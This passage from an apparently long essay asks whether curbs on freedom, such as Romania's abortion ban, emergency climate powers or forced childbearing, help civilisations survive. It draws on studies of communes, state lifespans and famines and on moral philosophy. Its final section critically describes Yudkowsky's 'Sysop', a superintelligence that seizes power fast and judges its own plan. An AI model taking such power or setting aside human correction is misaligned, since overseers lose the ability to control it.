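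The ban may have had some lasting effect. Fertility in the late 1980s was still about a fifth higher than before the ban, and just above the roughly 2.1 births per woman that a population needs to replace itself. It dropped again after repeal. But we cannot observe Romania without the ban, and birth rates fell across Eastern Europe in the 1990s as the old economies collapsed, so nobody can attribute the whole drop to repeal.

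The ban also answered no emergency. At 1.9 births per woman, a population takes about seven generations to halve, or nearly two centuries. That left plenty of time to try child benefits, housing or nurseries, and to see what worked. (The rulers of a generation ship would have less time, and fewer smugglers to contend with.)

Romania fits Mill's and Popper's argument in one respect. Its abortion ban killed women for 23 years, and the government kept the ban until people overthrew the regime. But the case is not evidence that the ban shortened the regime's life, because communist governments without such a ban fell in the same year.

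### Strict communes

Nineteenth-century American communes provide the best-known evidence that discipline helps a group to last. *Cooperation and Commune Longevity* (Sosis and Bressler, 2003) compiles records of the rituals and restrictions that 83 of these communes imposed on their members. All 83 depended on shared labour, so a commune that couldn't stop free-riding would probably break up.

The religious communes that demanded more of their members lasted longer, out of 30 studied, but extra demands made no such difference among the secular ones. According to a passage from the *Economist* quoted on the blog Overcoming Bias, a secular commune's yearly risk of breaking up could be as much as four times that of a religious one. If 3% of religious communes and 12% of secular ones dissolved each year, 54% of the religious communes would be left after 20 years, compared with 8% of the secular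 ones.

The simple theory of costly membership does not explain this. Religion plays no part in the theory, so a ban on tobacco or meat should screen out freeloaders equally well in a socialist commune. The *Economist* concluded that rules were not enough unless members also believed, roughly, that the rules were sacred. The founders of strict religious communes may also have attracted unusually devoted people, who would have stayed together under easier rules.

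Later evidence makes religion itself look less important. Bader, Mencken and Parker (2019), in *Where Have All the Communes Gone*, analysed 454 modern American communes and found no significant direct effect of religion on survival after controlling for other differences. The number of members, the commune's age and whether it owned its land all mattered. They pointed out that earlier conclusions typically came from comparisons without such controls. Modern communes may also differ from the nineteenth-century ones that Sosis and Bressler studied, so the newer result doesn't refute theirs.

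For a government, the more important limit is that members joined these communes by choice and could leave. A demanding rule reveals who is committed only if people can refuse it. When a state imposes the same rule on everyone and closes the border, the loyal and the disloyal both obey, so the state cannot tell them apart and has to go back to watching and punishing people. The communes therefore support the view that free people can benefit from binding themselves to demanding rules, but they do not show that rulers should impose such rules.

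### The ages of old states

Marten Scheffer and colleagues (2023) studied how a state's risk of ending changes with age, using the methods actuaries use to study human deaths. Their main dataset, MOROS, contained 324 states from 2000 BC to AD 1800. They checked the results against 291 societies in another databank, Seshat.

Scheffer and his colleagues found that a state's risk of ending rose for about two centuries and then stayed roughly constant at a high level, according to Resilience's *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024). If states did not age, they would be as likely to end in their first year as in their hundredth. The risk rises far more steeply for people. A person's risk of dying doubles every six or seven years, according to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023).

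Part of the pattern could come from missing records. A kingdom that collapsed after ten years may have left nothing for archaeologists to find, and historians may call a short-lived government a rebellion rather than a state. Wand (2024) tested this in *A Bayesian Approach to Survivorship Bias in Historical Data Analysis* with a model in which a state's risk of ending stays constant, but longer-lived states are more likely to be in the dataset. His model fitted the MOROS data almost exactly as well as the ageing model did, and the Seshat data slightly less well. He did not claim to have refuted the ageing result.

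Another difficulty is deciding what counts as the end of a state. Kemp (2024), in *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset*, explains that it can be a full collapse of political and economic institutions, but also a change of dynasty or form of government, such as Rome's shift from republic to empire. The Romans lost much of their political freedom in that shift but kept their state. The republic had lasted nearly 500 years, and the empire in the west lasted about 500 more.

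Scheffer and his colleagues suggested several reasons why states might weaken with age, including growing inequality, environmental damage and institutions that extract wealth from the many for the few. They did not test these reasons or measure freedom. A state's risk of ending could rise with age because its rulers gradually stop listening, but it could equally rise because the founding generation's discipline wears off. Co-author Tim Lenton said in a University of Exeter announcement that some societies survived their crises and lived much longer, but "had to reinvent themselves in the process". That is closer to Popper's view, though a determined autocrat can also reinvent a state.

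### Does domination make societies fragile?

Luke Kemp, who built MOROS and worked with Scheffer on the study, went further in his book *Goliath's Curse* (2025). He uses "Goliaths" for large societies built on several hierarchies, backed by the threat of violence, in which some people dominate others. According to Publishers Weekly's review, he argues that out-of-control oligarchy has caused societies to break down throughout history. Hunter-gatherers could split up and rejoin as conditions changed, but farming societies tied people to the land and made most of them work for somebody else.

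The average state lasted 326 years and the largest only 155, according to the Kirkus review of Luke Kemp's *Goliath's Curse*. Kemp also thinks that collapse is sometimes an improvement, and that Somalis were better off without their dictatorship. Resilience mentions an estimate that wealth inequality in the late western Roman Empire had reached three-quarters of the possible maximum, so most Romans had little to lose if the state fell. *Frequent disturbances enhanced the resilience of past human populations*, a study of population declines, found that survivors coped better with later shocks.

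The gap between 326 and 155 years is a weak test of Kemp's thesis because it compares large states with the average, rather than dominated societies with free ones. Nearly all premodern states were harsh by modern standards, so the data contain very few free ones. Large states may be fragile for reasons other than domination. In the computer simulation in *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states*, about 30% of states collapsed from within and growing neighbours annexed the rest. But all the largest empires collapsed from within, since few rivals could invade them.

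The simulation also suggests how free societies could disappear even if Kemp is right that Goliaths are fragile. If each Goliath lasts 155 years but absorbs its smaller neighbours in that time, and another Goliath follows when it falls, most people will live under one for most of history.

In *A Generalized Gompertz Law for the Rise and Fall of Empires*, Roman, Jayakumar and Wiesner (2026) attribute the fall of empires to the burden of administration rather than to domination. In their model, an empire's territory grows at the yearly rate *r*(1 − *e*^(*αt*)), where *r* is the growth rate without that burden and *t* is the number of years since the empire's peak, negative before it. The burden is *e*^(*αt*), which increases by a fixed percentage every year. They estimate *α* at about 7% a year for the British Empire. At that value, the burden lowers the growth rate by about a quarter twenty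 years before the peak and reduces it to zero at the peak. Twenty years after the peak, the burden is four times as large as it was at the peak, and the empire shrinks at a yearly rate of about 3*r*.

They fitted this curve to 14 empires and found signs of the burden in the historical record. Britain's Colonial Service, for instance, grew by between 5% and 7% a year, from about 1,000 overseas officers around 1900 to nearly 18,000 posts in 1954.

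The fit is less impressive than it sounds because the equation always produces one rise and one fall, three adjustable numbers set its shape for each empire, and all 14 empires rose and fell. Roman and colleagues also removed some abrupt losses of territory from the data and chose a different measure of the burden for each case they examined: officials for Britain, state spending for Qing China and the square root of economic output for Nazi Germany. The curve fits Nazi Germany's collapse quite well, even though the Allied armies did much to cause it. A growing bureaucracy may also be part of how a state dominates people, in which case Kemp is describing the same thing as Roman and colleagues.

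Reviewers have mostly praised Kemp's book. Peace Magazine's review *Goliath’s Curse* (2026) calls the book an "all-encompassing grand narrative" and notes that, as Kemp is aware, 99.99% of the people who lived in the millennia it covers are missing from the historical record. This gap is a serious problem for any claim about how ordinary people fared before and after a collapse.

Modern regimes allow a more direct comparison, because political scientists have scored how democratic they are. *Cliophysics* (2010) applies one such scale, from −10 for full autocracy to 10 for full democracy, to African governments. The governments at both ends of the scale lasted longest, while most of the mixed regimes in the middle changed within five years. Both control and freedom can therefore keep a regime in power, but a dictator who only partly relaxes control may be in more danger than one who doesn't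 relax it at all. These results cover only how long governments last, and a great many people can die under a durable government.

### Famine and the free press

Famine is a better test of whether freedom keeps people alive. The economist Amartya Sen argued that "there has never been a famine in a functioning multiparty democracy". In his account, people starve when they can no longer buy or otherwise obtain food, often while the country has enough of it. Governments can nearly always prevent famine by distributing food or creating paid work. In a democracy, newspapers alert the government that people are going hungry, and voters punish it at elections if it does nothing.

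China's Great Leap Forward, from 1958 to 1962, shows how disastrous a policy can become when people are afraid to criticise it or report its failures. Mao's government forced peasants into giant communes and set impossible targets for grain and steel. Local officials were afraid to admit failure and reported harvests that did not exist, and the state took its share of grain based on those false figures. When the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the policy in a private letter in 1959, Mao dismissed him and continued it. Most estimates of deaths from the resulting famine range from 15 to 45 million.

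*Democracies and Famines* recounts that by 1990 the free-speech organisation Article 19 was describing censorship as a cause of famine, partly because of what happened in China. But both the Communist Party's rule and the Chinese people as a whole survived that famine, which resulted from one of the worst errors any government has ever made. The Party still governs China, and the population recovered, passing one billion in the early 1980s.

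One weakness of Sen's slogan is that the word "functioning" can be used to exclude awkward cases. *Sen on famines and democracy* (Crooked Timber, 2005) complains that the claim can count even Mugabe's Zimbabwe in its favour, so it looks designed to have no counterexamples. We can learn little from such a claim about real democracies, many of which function badly.

The Indian state of Bihar suffered a famine in 1966 and 1967, when India was a democracy with a fairly free press. Official figures imply between 50,000 and 175,000 extra deaths in a population of about 50 million, though some scholars consider the figures unreliable. The central government at first refused to accept how serious the crisis was, and the state government would not declare a famine before an election. Most of the grain that eventually arrived came from the United States.

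In *Famine Mortality, Rational Political Inactivity, and International Food Aid*, Plümper and Neumayer (2007) use Bihar to argue that letting people starve can win votes. Helping them costs everyone else money, through taxes or higher food prices. If the hungry are a small minority, a government may lose more votes by acting than by doing nothing. An autocrat faces a similar choice, but he can protect the few hungry people who matter to him and ignore the rest.

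They tested this on 130 poorer countries between 1972 and 2000. The data include 35 famines in which people died, 9 of them in democracies. Slightly less than a third of the countries were democratic, so democracies had only a few fewer famines than their share. The average famine killed about 43,000 people in democracies and 82,000 in autocracies.

These averages depend heavily on single disasters. The 1974 famine in Bangladesh killed an estimated 1.5 million people, and without it the average for autocracies falls to about 25,000, below that for democracies. Excluding the worst famine in a democracy, in Sudan in 1988, lowers the democratic average to about 17,000. The sample omits the North Korean famine for lack of data and begins too late to include the famine of the Great Leap Forward, so it leaves out some of the strongest evidence for Sen's argument.

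Plümper and Neumayer's statistical model is more informative than the averages because it accounts for civil war, income, population and rainfall. In the model, more democratic countries had fewer famine deaths. Democracies also made much better use of foreign food aid, and the difference was greatest when a large part of the population was hungry. The result remained when Plümper and Neumayer randomly changed some of the death tolls by as much as half.

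Other comparisons mostly agree with Sen. In the World Peace Foundation's *Famine in the Dark* (2025), Alex de Waal compared famines in several countries with those countries' scores for freedom of expression, on a scale from zero to one. Only one famine in a country scoring 0.5 or more killed at least 100,000 people, in southern Sudan in 1988. He suggested that the exceptions occurred where governments were too weak to act or where the famine struck minorities with little political influence.

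A separate World Peace Foundation article counts 22 famines in Africa since independence. Thirteen happened in countries with no meaningful elections, eight in countries with unfree elections, and one, in Nigeria in 2016, in an electoral democracy. None happened in a liberal democracy. Whether this suggests that democracy prevents famine depends partly on how common democracies were. The study covers about 2,500 years of government, counting each country separately. If a tenth of those years were democratic, we would expect about two famines in democracies by chance, which is hardly different from one. Seventeen of the 22 famines also happened during wars, and a war can both cause a famine and bring soldiers to power.

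This is fairly good evidence that free countries suffer fewer famine deaths, but poor evidence for Sen's claim that they never have famines. It also suggests that freedom helps by giving governments both information about hunger and political pressure to relieve it. In China, few people dared to tell the government the truth. In Bihar, newspapers could report the hunger, but help still came late because the hungry had too little political influence.

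### Weapons that leave no second chance

None of these societies could have destroyed the world, and the argument for variety depends on that. Suppose the world has 100 independent communities, and each has a 1% chance per century of ruining itself. About one fails each century, and the others can take in the survivors and learn from what happened. Now suppose that each instead has a 1% chance per century of releasing something that kills everyone. The chance that at least one does so within a century is 63%, so the communities' independence, which protected humanity in the first case, endangers it in the second.

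A single authority with a 5% chance of causing extinction would then be much safer than the 100 communities. But if each community's chance were one in 10,000, their combined risk would be 1%, and the single authority would be more dangerous. The history of famines and empires provides no evidence about which figure for the communities is closer to the truth.

Learning from mistakes also requires somebody to survive them. India could improve its famine relief after Bihar, but extinction would leave nobody to improve the safety rules. Popper's partial answer was that people can criticise a plan, and reject it, before they carry it out. Open criticism should therefore be worth more when the first mistake may leave no chance to correct it. But critics of a dangerous technology need to know how it works, and the same knowledge would help anyone who wants to misuse it. Independent reviewers with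 access to secret designs might provide some of the benefit, but they are a small group whom the authority can choose.

Past societies also had neighbours who could help, as when American grain reached Bihar. According to his publisher, Penguin, Kemp thinks a future collapse will probably be "global, swift and irreversible". A global collapse would leave no unaffected countries to send help. Scheffer was more cautious in Resource's *Civilisations have a 200-year average lifespan* (2023), saying that modern technology and economic cooperation may make today's states more stable, and that it is unclear whether the old pattern still applies to them.

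AI enforcement would change several of the mechanisms. Mao's officials lied about the harvest because they were frightened. Automated inspectors could count the grain directly, so a future dictatorship might learn about a famine without a free press. Machines could also detect free-riders with little effort and take over much of the administration that Roman and colleagues blame for the decline of empires. These changes, together with the other ways technology could stabilise a totalitarian state, might let a controlled society last far longer than any in the historical data.

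Its subjects would not necessarily be safer. In Bihar the authorities had the information but lacked a strong enough reason to act on it, and a ruler who needed neither voters nor workers would have even less reason. Better instruments also correct only mistakes of fact. If the government's aims were themselves wrong, as Ceaușescu's were, accurate figures would help it pursue them more efficiently, and only people free to object and able to remove it could stop it.

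## Whether survival can justify overriding rights

Even if free societies usually last longer, a particular restriction might make a civilisation safer. A governing power that found one would have to decide whether it may impose the restriction on people who refuse it, and it couldn't learn the answer from history.

Someone could defend two different laws with the same estimate of how much they reduce the risk of extinction. One would ban private possession of a dangerous pathogen, such as the smallpox virus. The other would require every healthy woman to have three children, because the government fears its people will die out. Most people would accept the ban but find compulsory childbearing appalling.

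### The argument from stakes

Greaves and MacAskill argue in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* that the best option is often the one that most improves the far future, because the future will probably contain far more people than the present. According to Curran's *Longtermism and aggregation* (2025), they expect at least 100 trillion future people on a very conservative calculation and think a quadrillion is more reasonable. If 100 trillion people are to come, reducing the risk of extinction by one in a billion is worth 100,000 lives in expectation.

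That is a claim about which results are best. Many people think rights and duties also matter, whatever the results, and Greaves and MacAskill offer these people a separate argument. According to the Effective Altruism Forum post *In defense of stakes sensitivity*, the argument's premise is that people ought to choose a nearly best option when a great deal of value is at stake, the personal sacrifice is comparatively minor, and there are "no serious side-constraints".

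A philanthropist choosing where to donate can meet these conditions, but a government that forces women to have children does not, because it violates a serious side constraint and demands a large sacrifice. The premise therefore does not support compulsory childbearing, however many people may live in the future. It could support the pathogen ban, provided nobody has a right to keep pathogens such as smallpox.

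Someone who wants to override rights needs a stronger premise, such as the claim that constraints and personal prerogatives tend to be insignificant when the stakes are high enough. Mogensen argues in *Staking Our Future* that there are strong grounds for rejecting this claim. *In defense of stakes sensitivity* defends the weaker version as "extremely modest" and notes that moderate deontologists, who treat rights as strong but not absolute, already allow even the most serious constraints to be overridden in some circumstances.

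If the size of the future were enough to justify overriding a right, any right could be overridden. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, cites an estimate that the universe could hold 10^58 digital people. On that figure, a one in 10^40 chance of saving the future is worth 10^18 lives, far more than the number of people who have ever lived. But nobody could tell whether a law has so small an effect. An opponent of compulsory childbearing could just as well say that it has a one in 10^40 chance of provoking a revolt that ends civilisation. A government can't use probabilities this small to decide which way to act, so the argument from stakes is only useful when there is real evidence that a measure works.

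### Nozick's side constraints

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the American philosopher Robert Nozick distinguished respecting rights from minimising how often people violate them. Suppose a mob is burning houses and killing people over a crime, and it will stop only if the authorities punish somebody. An official who wants as few violations as possible would punish an innocent man. Nozick called this view a "utilitarianism of rights". If rights are side constraints, the official may not punish him, even though the mob will then violate more people's rights.

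Nozick's reason was that a society consists of separate people, each with one life, so it can't accept some pain now for a benefit later the way a single person can. A woman whom the state forces to bear a child for humanity's sake isn't compensated for her loss when humanity benefits.

The pathogen ban looks different from this point of view, because the owner of the virus is putting other people in danger. Nozick thought a community could prohibit some risky activities, even if most instances would harm nobody, so long as it compensated people whom the prohibition seriously disadvantaged. His example was an epileptic who may not drive and has to pay for other transport. A government could similarly close a virologist's private laboratory and give her a place in a secure one. It would arguably not be overriding any right of hers. (Searching everybody's freezer to enforce the ban would need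 a justification of its own.)

So a side constraint can forbid compulsory childbearing and permit the ban without anyone estimating the risk of extinction. It is harder to know what to do when respecting a right would lead to disaster. In a footnote, Nozick asked whether side constraints are absolute or whether people may violate them to prevent "catastrophic moral horror", but said he hoped largely to avoid the question.

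### Thresholds and supreme emergencies

One answer is that people's rights must be respected unless doing so would lead to too much harm, and beyond that point whether an act is permissible depends on its consequences. If the threshold is a million lives, the state may not torture an innocent person to save a thousand people but may do so to save two million. This fits what many people believe about extreme cases. Critics object that any threshold is arbitrary, since saving one more life can hardly make torture permissible. But many useful distinctions, such as the one between a child and an adult, have no exact boundary, so the objection isn't decisive.

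Risk makes a threshold harder to defend. Suppose some danger has a 0.1% chance each year of killing all eight billion people alive. A law that halved that chance would save four million lives a year in expectation, which is above the threshold for every year the danger lasts. If the 100 trillion expected future people count as well, a measure reaches the threshold when it reduces the risk of extinction by one in 100 million. A right that could be overridden that easily would protect hardly anyone, so a defender of thresholds could count only disasters that are likely to happen unless someone violates the right.

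In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), the political theorist Michael Walzer considered whether a "supreme emergency" could justify attacking civilians in war. He required the danger to be imminent and far worse in kind than ordinary military defeat. His main example was Britain's bombing of German cities. He thought the bombing might have been justified while Britain stood alone against the Nazis with no other effective weapon. Once the Soviet Union and the United States had joined the war, Britain had other ways to win, and most of the German civilians killed in the bombing died after that. Walzer held that even in a real supreme emergency, leaders who kill the innocent do wrong and carry the guilt for it.

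These two views lead to opposite conclusions about a danger that lasts for centuries. A disaster with a 0.1% chance of happening each year has about an even chance of happening within 700 years, but it is never imminent. The state could therefore never override a right because of it under Walzer's test, but always could under the threshold based on expected deaths.

Both verdicts are uncomfortable, but there is a good reason to require that a danger be imminent. When a danger is far off, people have time to try something else, such as developing vaccines or making it easier to raise children. This reason doesn't apply to a distant danger that people can prevent only now. If engineers will switch on an uncontrollable machine next week, people have only until then to prevent the damage, even if it will take a century to occur. A sensible version of Walzer's test would therefore depend on how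 soon the last chance to act will pass. That version might justify stopping the engineers, but not restricting everyone for the next 700 years.

Falling birth rates are almost never a supreme emergency. Even at 1.4 births per woman, a population of eight billion would take roughly five centuries to fall to eight million.

A harder case is a plague that leaves 500 survivors, none of whom wants children. Humanity's last chance really would pass within a few decades. But if the state forced them to have children and their daughters felt the same way, it would have to compel the daughters too, and then the generation after them, so the exception would become permanent. The case for compulsion is stronger if the survivors' reluctance is temporary, and someone who accepts an exception for supreme emergencies may have to admit that compulsion could then be excusable.

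### Jonas and genuine human life

The German-born philosopher Hans Jonas gave survival a more central place. In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), he argued that modern technology had made humanity's future depend on what people do now, and that ethics needed a new first principle: people should act so that the effects of their actions are compatible with "the permanence of genuine human life". He thought the stakes were so high that people should give more weight to predictions of disaster than to equally credible predictions of success.

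The word "genuine" limits what may be sacrificed for survival. Torres explains that Jonas thought human beings matter because they are the only creatures known to be capable of moral responsibility, which depends on their freedom. If people disappeared, so would morality. A government that kept everyone alive but turned them into contented dependants who decided nothing would therefore seem to fail Jonas's test.

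Yet Jonas was willing to consider undemocratic rule. He doubted that voters would accept the sacrifices the future required, and thought that a well-intentioned and well-informed tyranny might be better able to impose them. He even considered whether rulers might have to deceive the public for its own good.

These two parts of his view fit together only if the tyranny is limited. People who live under it for a few years may keep the habits of responsible adults, but people whose ancestors have obeyed for ten generations because they were lied to probably won't. Their rulers could hardly claim to be preserving the capacity for responsibility.

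Jonas argued that humanity has a duty to keep itself in existence, and he thought this included a duty to reproduce, though not necessarily for every individual. A government can therefore encourage people to have children without requiring any particular person to do so. Compulsory childbearing lets an official make one of the most serious decisions in a person's life, so it damages the capacity for responsibility that Jonas wanted to preserve. The pathogen ban barely affects that capacity.

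### Safety and legitimacy

Mittiga (2021) offers a more careful argument for emergency rule in *Political Legitimacy, Authoritarianism, and Climate Change*. A government has what he calls foundational legitimacy if it can keep its citizens safe, now and in the future. It has contingent legitimacy if it also uses its power in ways they find acceptable, which today usually means respecting democracy and individual rights. He notes that standards of acceptability change. Many people once thought a king's legitimacy came from his ancestry.

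In ordinary times a government can keep people safe while respecting democracy and rights. Mittiga argues that when these conflict, safety comes first, because democracy and rights cannot last long without it. He points to Abraham Lincoln's suspension of habeas corpus in the American Civil War and to the restrictions on movement during the COVID-19 pandemic. If climate change became dangerous enough, the same reasoning might permit a government to censor climate denial or disqualify candidates with ties to polluting industries. He means this as a warning to act before things get that bad.

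Mittiga also says that emergency measures must be necessary, have a reasonable chance of success and go no further than the crisis requires. In the television version of *The Handmaid's Tale*, an official of Gilead, a theocracy that enslaves women to bear children, boasts of cutting carbon emissions by 78% in three years. Mittiga argues that no environmental policy could make such a regime legitimate.

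People have to be alive to vote, but this doesn't settle whether survival or freedom matters more when the two conflict. People also have to eat to have friends, and it would be odd to conclude that any meal is worth betraying a friend for. Mittiga says that the American revolutionary Patrick Henry, who demanded liberty or death, was objecting to oppression in normal conditions, not in a real emergency. But soldiers and dissidents sometimes risk death for freedom in real emergencies too. Safety also comes in degrees, so a government can always find something that would make people slightly safer. The argument from survival works best when the alternative is general collapse, and does little to justify a measure that cuts a 2% risk to 1%.

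Lazar and Wallace (2025), in *Resisting the Authoritarian Temptation*, object that emergency powers are for dangers that are urgent, sudden and temporary, because only such dangers make ordinary legislation impossible or inappropriate. Climate change is a slow danger, and "there is time to make laws". In their view, people who want emergency powers against it believe that democracies are unwilling to act, not that they are unable to. They also argue that democracies have done better on climate change than authoritarian states.

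Mittiga (2025), in *How to Confront No Ordinary Danger*, argues that a danger can be an emergency even if it is neither sudden nor brief. He imagines astronomers discovering that an asteroid will very probably hit the Earth by the end of the century, and that people can prevent this only if they start now and keep working for decades. He thinks this is plainly an emergency that could justify special powers. He also denies there is good evidence that either democracies or authoritarian states handle climate change better.

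The asteroid example shows that an emergency can be slow. It less clearly shows a need for special powers, since a parliament with decades to spare can pass an asteroid law like any other. The case is harder if parliament keeps refusing to act. Lazar and Wallace would call overriding it a rejection of democracy, and Mittiga could reply that the voters' great-grandchildren will die because of their decision. Mittiga would rather give authority to citizens' assemblies chosen by lot than to a dictator. Ellis (2025), in *A Strange Defense of Climate Democracy*, also disputes that the only choice is between today's democracies and authoritarian rule.

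Mittiga had also written in a book that policies "aimed at limiting reproduction" might become necessary, which Lazar and Wallace connected with China's one-child policy. Mittiga called the inference outrageous. He had meant contraception, tax incentives, and better education and jobs for women, and he saw no reason to think that forced abortion or sterilisation could ever pass his tests.

Compulsory childbearing would also do badly on these tests. It isn't necessary while gentler methods remain untried, and Romania suggests that people will find ways to evade it. But whether it is necessary or would succeed depends on facts that could change. The principle that rules out forced births in every case is a side constraint, closer to Mittiga's remark about Gilead that some violations are too horrifying for any good result to make them legitimate.

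His account also has a problem with dangers that last for centuries. He expects a long crisis to change what people consider acceptable, much as governments became responsible for unemployment insurance and pensions after the Great Depression. He hopes for improvements, such as officials who speak for future generations, which Wales already has. But people who grow up under a harsh law can also come to accept it. If a government has controlled the schools for two hundred years, its citizens' belief that childbearing is a public duty is weak evidence that they have such a duty.

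### One complaint at a time

The arguments so far have mostly added up small benefits to many people, but contractualists such as T. M. Scanlon do not. They hold that an act is right if it follows a principle nobody could reasonably reject. A person may object only to what the principle does to her, and her objection is compared with each other person's separately, so one person facing death outweighs any number of people facing a headache.

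Curran uses this to challenge the argument from stakes. In her example, a philanthropist can pay for treatment that will almost certainly save ten dying patients, or fund AI safety research that would halve a one-in-a-million risk of a disaster killing all 100 million people in a country. The research saves 50 lives in expectation, so it looks five times as good. But it improves each citizen's chance of living by only one in two million, while the treatment would almost certainly save each patient, so comparing individuals one at a time strongly favours the patients.

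Some philosophers let weaker claims add up when they are close enough in strength to the strongest one, so that saving ten people from quadriplegia can outweigh saving one from death. Curran doesn't think this justifies the research. She suggests that a smaller harm is close enough to a larger one only if a person may refuse to bear the smaller harm to spare someone else the larger. It would be wrong for a passer-by to refuse to help a child choking across the road because of a tiny risk of being hit by a car. By this test, a tiny risk of death is not close enough to near-certain death.

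Curran rejects the natural objection that fifty real people will die if the philanthropist chooses the patients. In her example, either everyone in the country dies or nobody does, and the research almost certainly makes no difference, so the philanthropist can't tell the patients that he expects to save anybody else. She agrees that the objection would matter if the citizens' risks were independent, since about fifty of them would then actually die.

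On this theory, fifty scattered deaths count for a lot, while a tiny chance of losing 100 million people at once counts for very little, even though the expected number of deaths is the same. People who think the loss of a whole society is especially bad will feel that this ranking is backwards.

In *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*, Curran considers a volcano with a 0.05% chance of destroying a city of ten million. The government can either protect the city or save one man who is dying elsewhere. Her reasoning seems to favour saving the man, but governments are surely allowed to prepare for eruptions. She suggests judging whole programmes instead of single projects. A state that protected 5,000 such cities, each with an independent risk, would have about a 92% chance of saving at least one.

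She doubts that this would help with catastrophes in the far future, where each project makes so little difference. If each project had a one in two million chance of preventing a disaster, it would take about 4.6 million independent projects to have a 90% chance that at least one succeeds. She also admits that useless projects can go unnoticed in a justified programme. A governing power could exploit this by adding a ban on criticising the health ministry to a sound package of rules on pathogens. People should therefore ask what each restriction adds to the package.

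Longtermists can also reject the theory, and the volcano case gives them some reason to. Karri Heikkinen, who finds the same conflict between the theory and longtermism, thinks longtermists would do better to argue against views that restrict adding up claims than to try to accommodate those views.

Curran's examples are about whom to help. Most people think harming someone takes more justification than not helping them, so Curran's objection should be even stronger against a law that imposes a grave burden. Forced pregnancy is such a burden, and no individual's one-in-two-million gain comes close to outweighing it. The smallpox ban is different because the complaints against it are also weak. If it lowers everyone's chance of dying in an epidemic by one in 10,000, each person gains more than a collector loses by giving up a vial of smallpox.

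The objection is much weaker when a measure has a large effect. Suppose temporarily halting an AI project would cut everyone's chance of being killed by it from 10% to 5%. Each living person would then have a claim 100,000 times as strong as those of the citizens in Curran's example, even without counting future people. Contractualists could accept quite serious burdens for that. Curran also says that claims from the far future are weak mainly because people have so little control over it. A superintelligent governing power might have much more control, and future people's claims on it would then be stronger.

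### People who may never exist

Curran assumes that the size of the future population is fixed and that future people can have complaints just as present people can. These assumptions are harmless for the pathogen ban, which protects people who are alive now or will be born anyway. But they are a problem for compulsory childbearing, because the people it is supposed to benefit would not otherwise exist.

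Someone who is never born can't be deprived of anything, so it is hard to see who would hold a claim to exist. If possible people had such claims, a couple who stopped at two happy children would be wronging every other child they might have had, which few people believe. It is much more plausible that a child who will exist has a claim not to inherit a world full of engineered smallpox.

Someone can think that a world with more happy people is better without thinking that anybody has a right to be in it. Torres helps to separate these ideas by distinguishing Going Extinct, the process by which humanity ends, from Being Extinct, the absence of people afterwards. What Torres calls equivalence views hold that extinction is bad only because of the suffering and early deaths involved in Going Extinct. Further-loss views hold that Being Extinct is also bad.

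The two kinds of view disagree most sharply about voluntary childlessness. The philosopher Jan Narveson would find nothing wrong if everyone freely decided not to have children and the last person died peacefully. Henry Sidgwick, a Victorian utilitarian, thought a universal refusal to have children would be "the greatest of conceivable crimes". Derek Parfit held that the difference between 99% of people dying and everyone dying is far greater than the difference between peace and 99% dying, because only everyone's death would end humanity's future.

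A government can restrict access to smallpox without first settling the ethics of extinction, because almost everyone in that debate can support the pathogen ban. Even most people who think the world would be better without humans object to killing anyone. The philosopher David Benatar, for example, accepts extinction only if people choose not to reproduce.

By contrast, a government would probably have to adopt a further-loss view to defend compulsory childbearing as a way to prevent extinction, and even that wouldn't be enough. Even if Sidgwick is right that an empty world would be a terrible loss, it could still be wrong to force a particular woman to have children to prevent it. Similarly, many people think the destruction of great works of art would be a loss to the world, but they don't think the state may conscript painters.

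An equivalence theorist has one reason to worry about childlessness. The last generation would grow old with no younger people to look after them, and many might despair at knowing that nothing they cared about would continue. Torres notes that even Benatar thinks it might be justified to create some new people to make the final decades less miserable. A contractualist can count these complaints too, because they come from people who will exist. They are a reasonable case for paying parents well or building machines to care for the old, but a weak one for forced births, since the children would eventually face the same problem in old age.

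Freedom may also be a reason to want humanity to continue. Barrett and Schmidt, in *Longtermist political philosophy*, find that the conflict between longtermism and values such as freedom and democracy is less obvious than it first appears, and that some of these values might even support longtermism independently. If it matters that people can direct their own lives, it matters for people in the next millennium as well as for those alive today. That is a good reason to keep smallpox away from anyone who might release it, but a poor one for compelling women to bear children, because the law would also require each daughter born under it to have three children.

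## Superintelligent governors designed to respect what people want

A government that forces people to have children puts a survival goal above what its citizens want. Designers could instead build a superintelligent governor whose purpose is to do what people want. It would protect the civilisation because people want to live, and it would have no separate goal for which to sacrifice them. But somebody would still have to decide what people want, and what to do when they want different things.

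### The Sysop

Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, described a "Transition Guide", a friendly AI so much more intelligent than people that it could change the world in ways no human group could. It would have to decide whether to acquire this power and how to use it. Yudkowsky thought it should acquire it as fast as possible. In his view, people tend to abuse power because evolution favoured ancestors who did, and a designed mind need not share this tendency. He said his advice depended strictly on the claim that power corrupts only humans.

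Yudkowsky expected the Guide to build or become the Sysop, his operating system for the world, which would eventually cover all of human space. Just as an ordinary operating system stops one program from overwriting another's memory, the Sysop would stop people from using their own matter against anyone else, but otherwise let them do as they liked with it. He imagined a man who hates interference and never notices the Sysop until he tries to build a laser aimed at someone else's house and gets an error message.

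Everyone would receive an equal share of the Solar System, one six-billionth at the time. Including the Sun, each share would have more mass than Vesta, one of the largest asteroids. People could upload their minds to computers and claim their share, stay on Earth, or stay for a while to think about it. Earth has about 1/333,000 of the Solar System's mass, equal to the shares of about 18,000 people. Yudkowsky thought it fair to leave the planet to those who stayed if they made up at least 1/333,000 of humanity.

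To stop uploads from copying themselves into poverty, Yudkowsky suggested fixing the shares once, then requiring anyone who created a new citizen to give it a "Minimum Living Space". This might be enough computing power to run a mind at full speed, and store its new memories, until the end of the universe. Suppose a woman owns 1,000 times the minimum, and she and her copies keep splitting it equally in two. After nine rounds there are 512 people, each with slightly less than twice the minimum, so another equal split would break the rule.

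This rule protects new minds from destitution and keeps neighbours from paying for other people's copies. It also makes the freedom to have children depend on wealth, so anyone who had used up their share could have none. Yudkowsky offered the rule mainly to show that the problem was solvable.

He did not think a Sysop was good in itself, or that programmers should make it a fixed goal. He thought a friendly AI should drop the plan if the facts turned out differently, for instance if independent powers would stay peaceful, or if the frustration of people who hate Sysops would outweigh the suffering prevented. This makes the plan easier to correct than a fixed goal. But the AI itself would judge whether the plan was still needed, and once it had absorbed every independent power, nobody could observe how those powers would have behaved.

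### One aggressor among many

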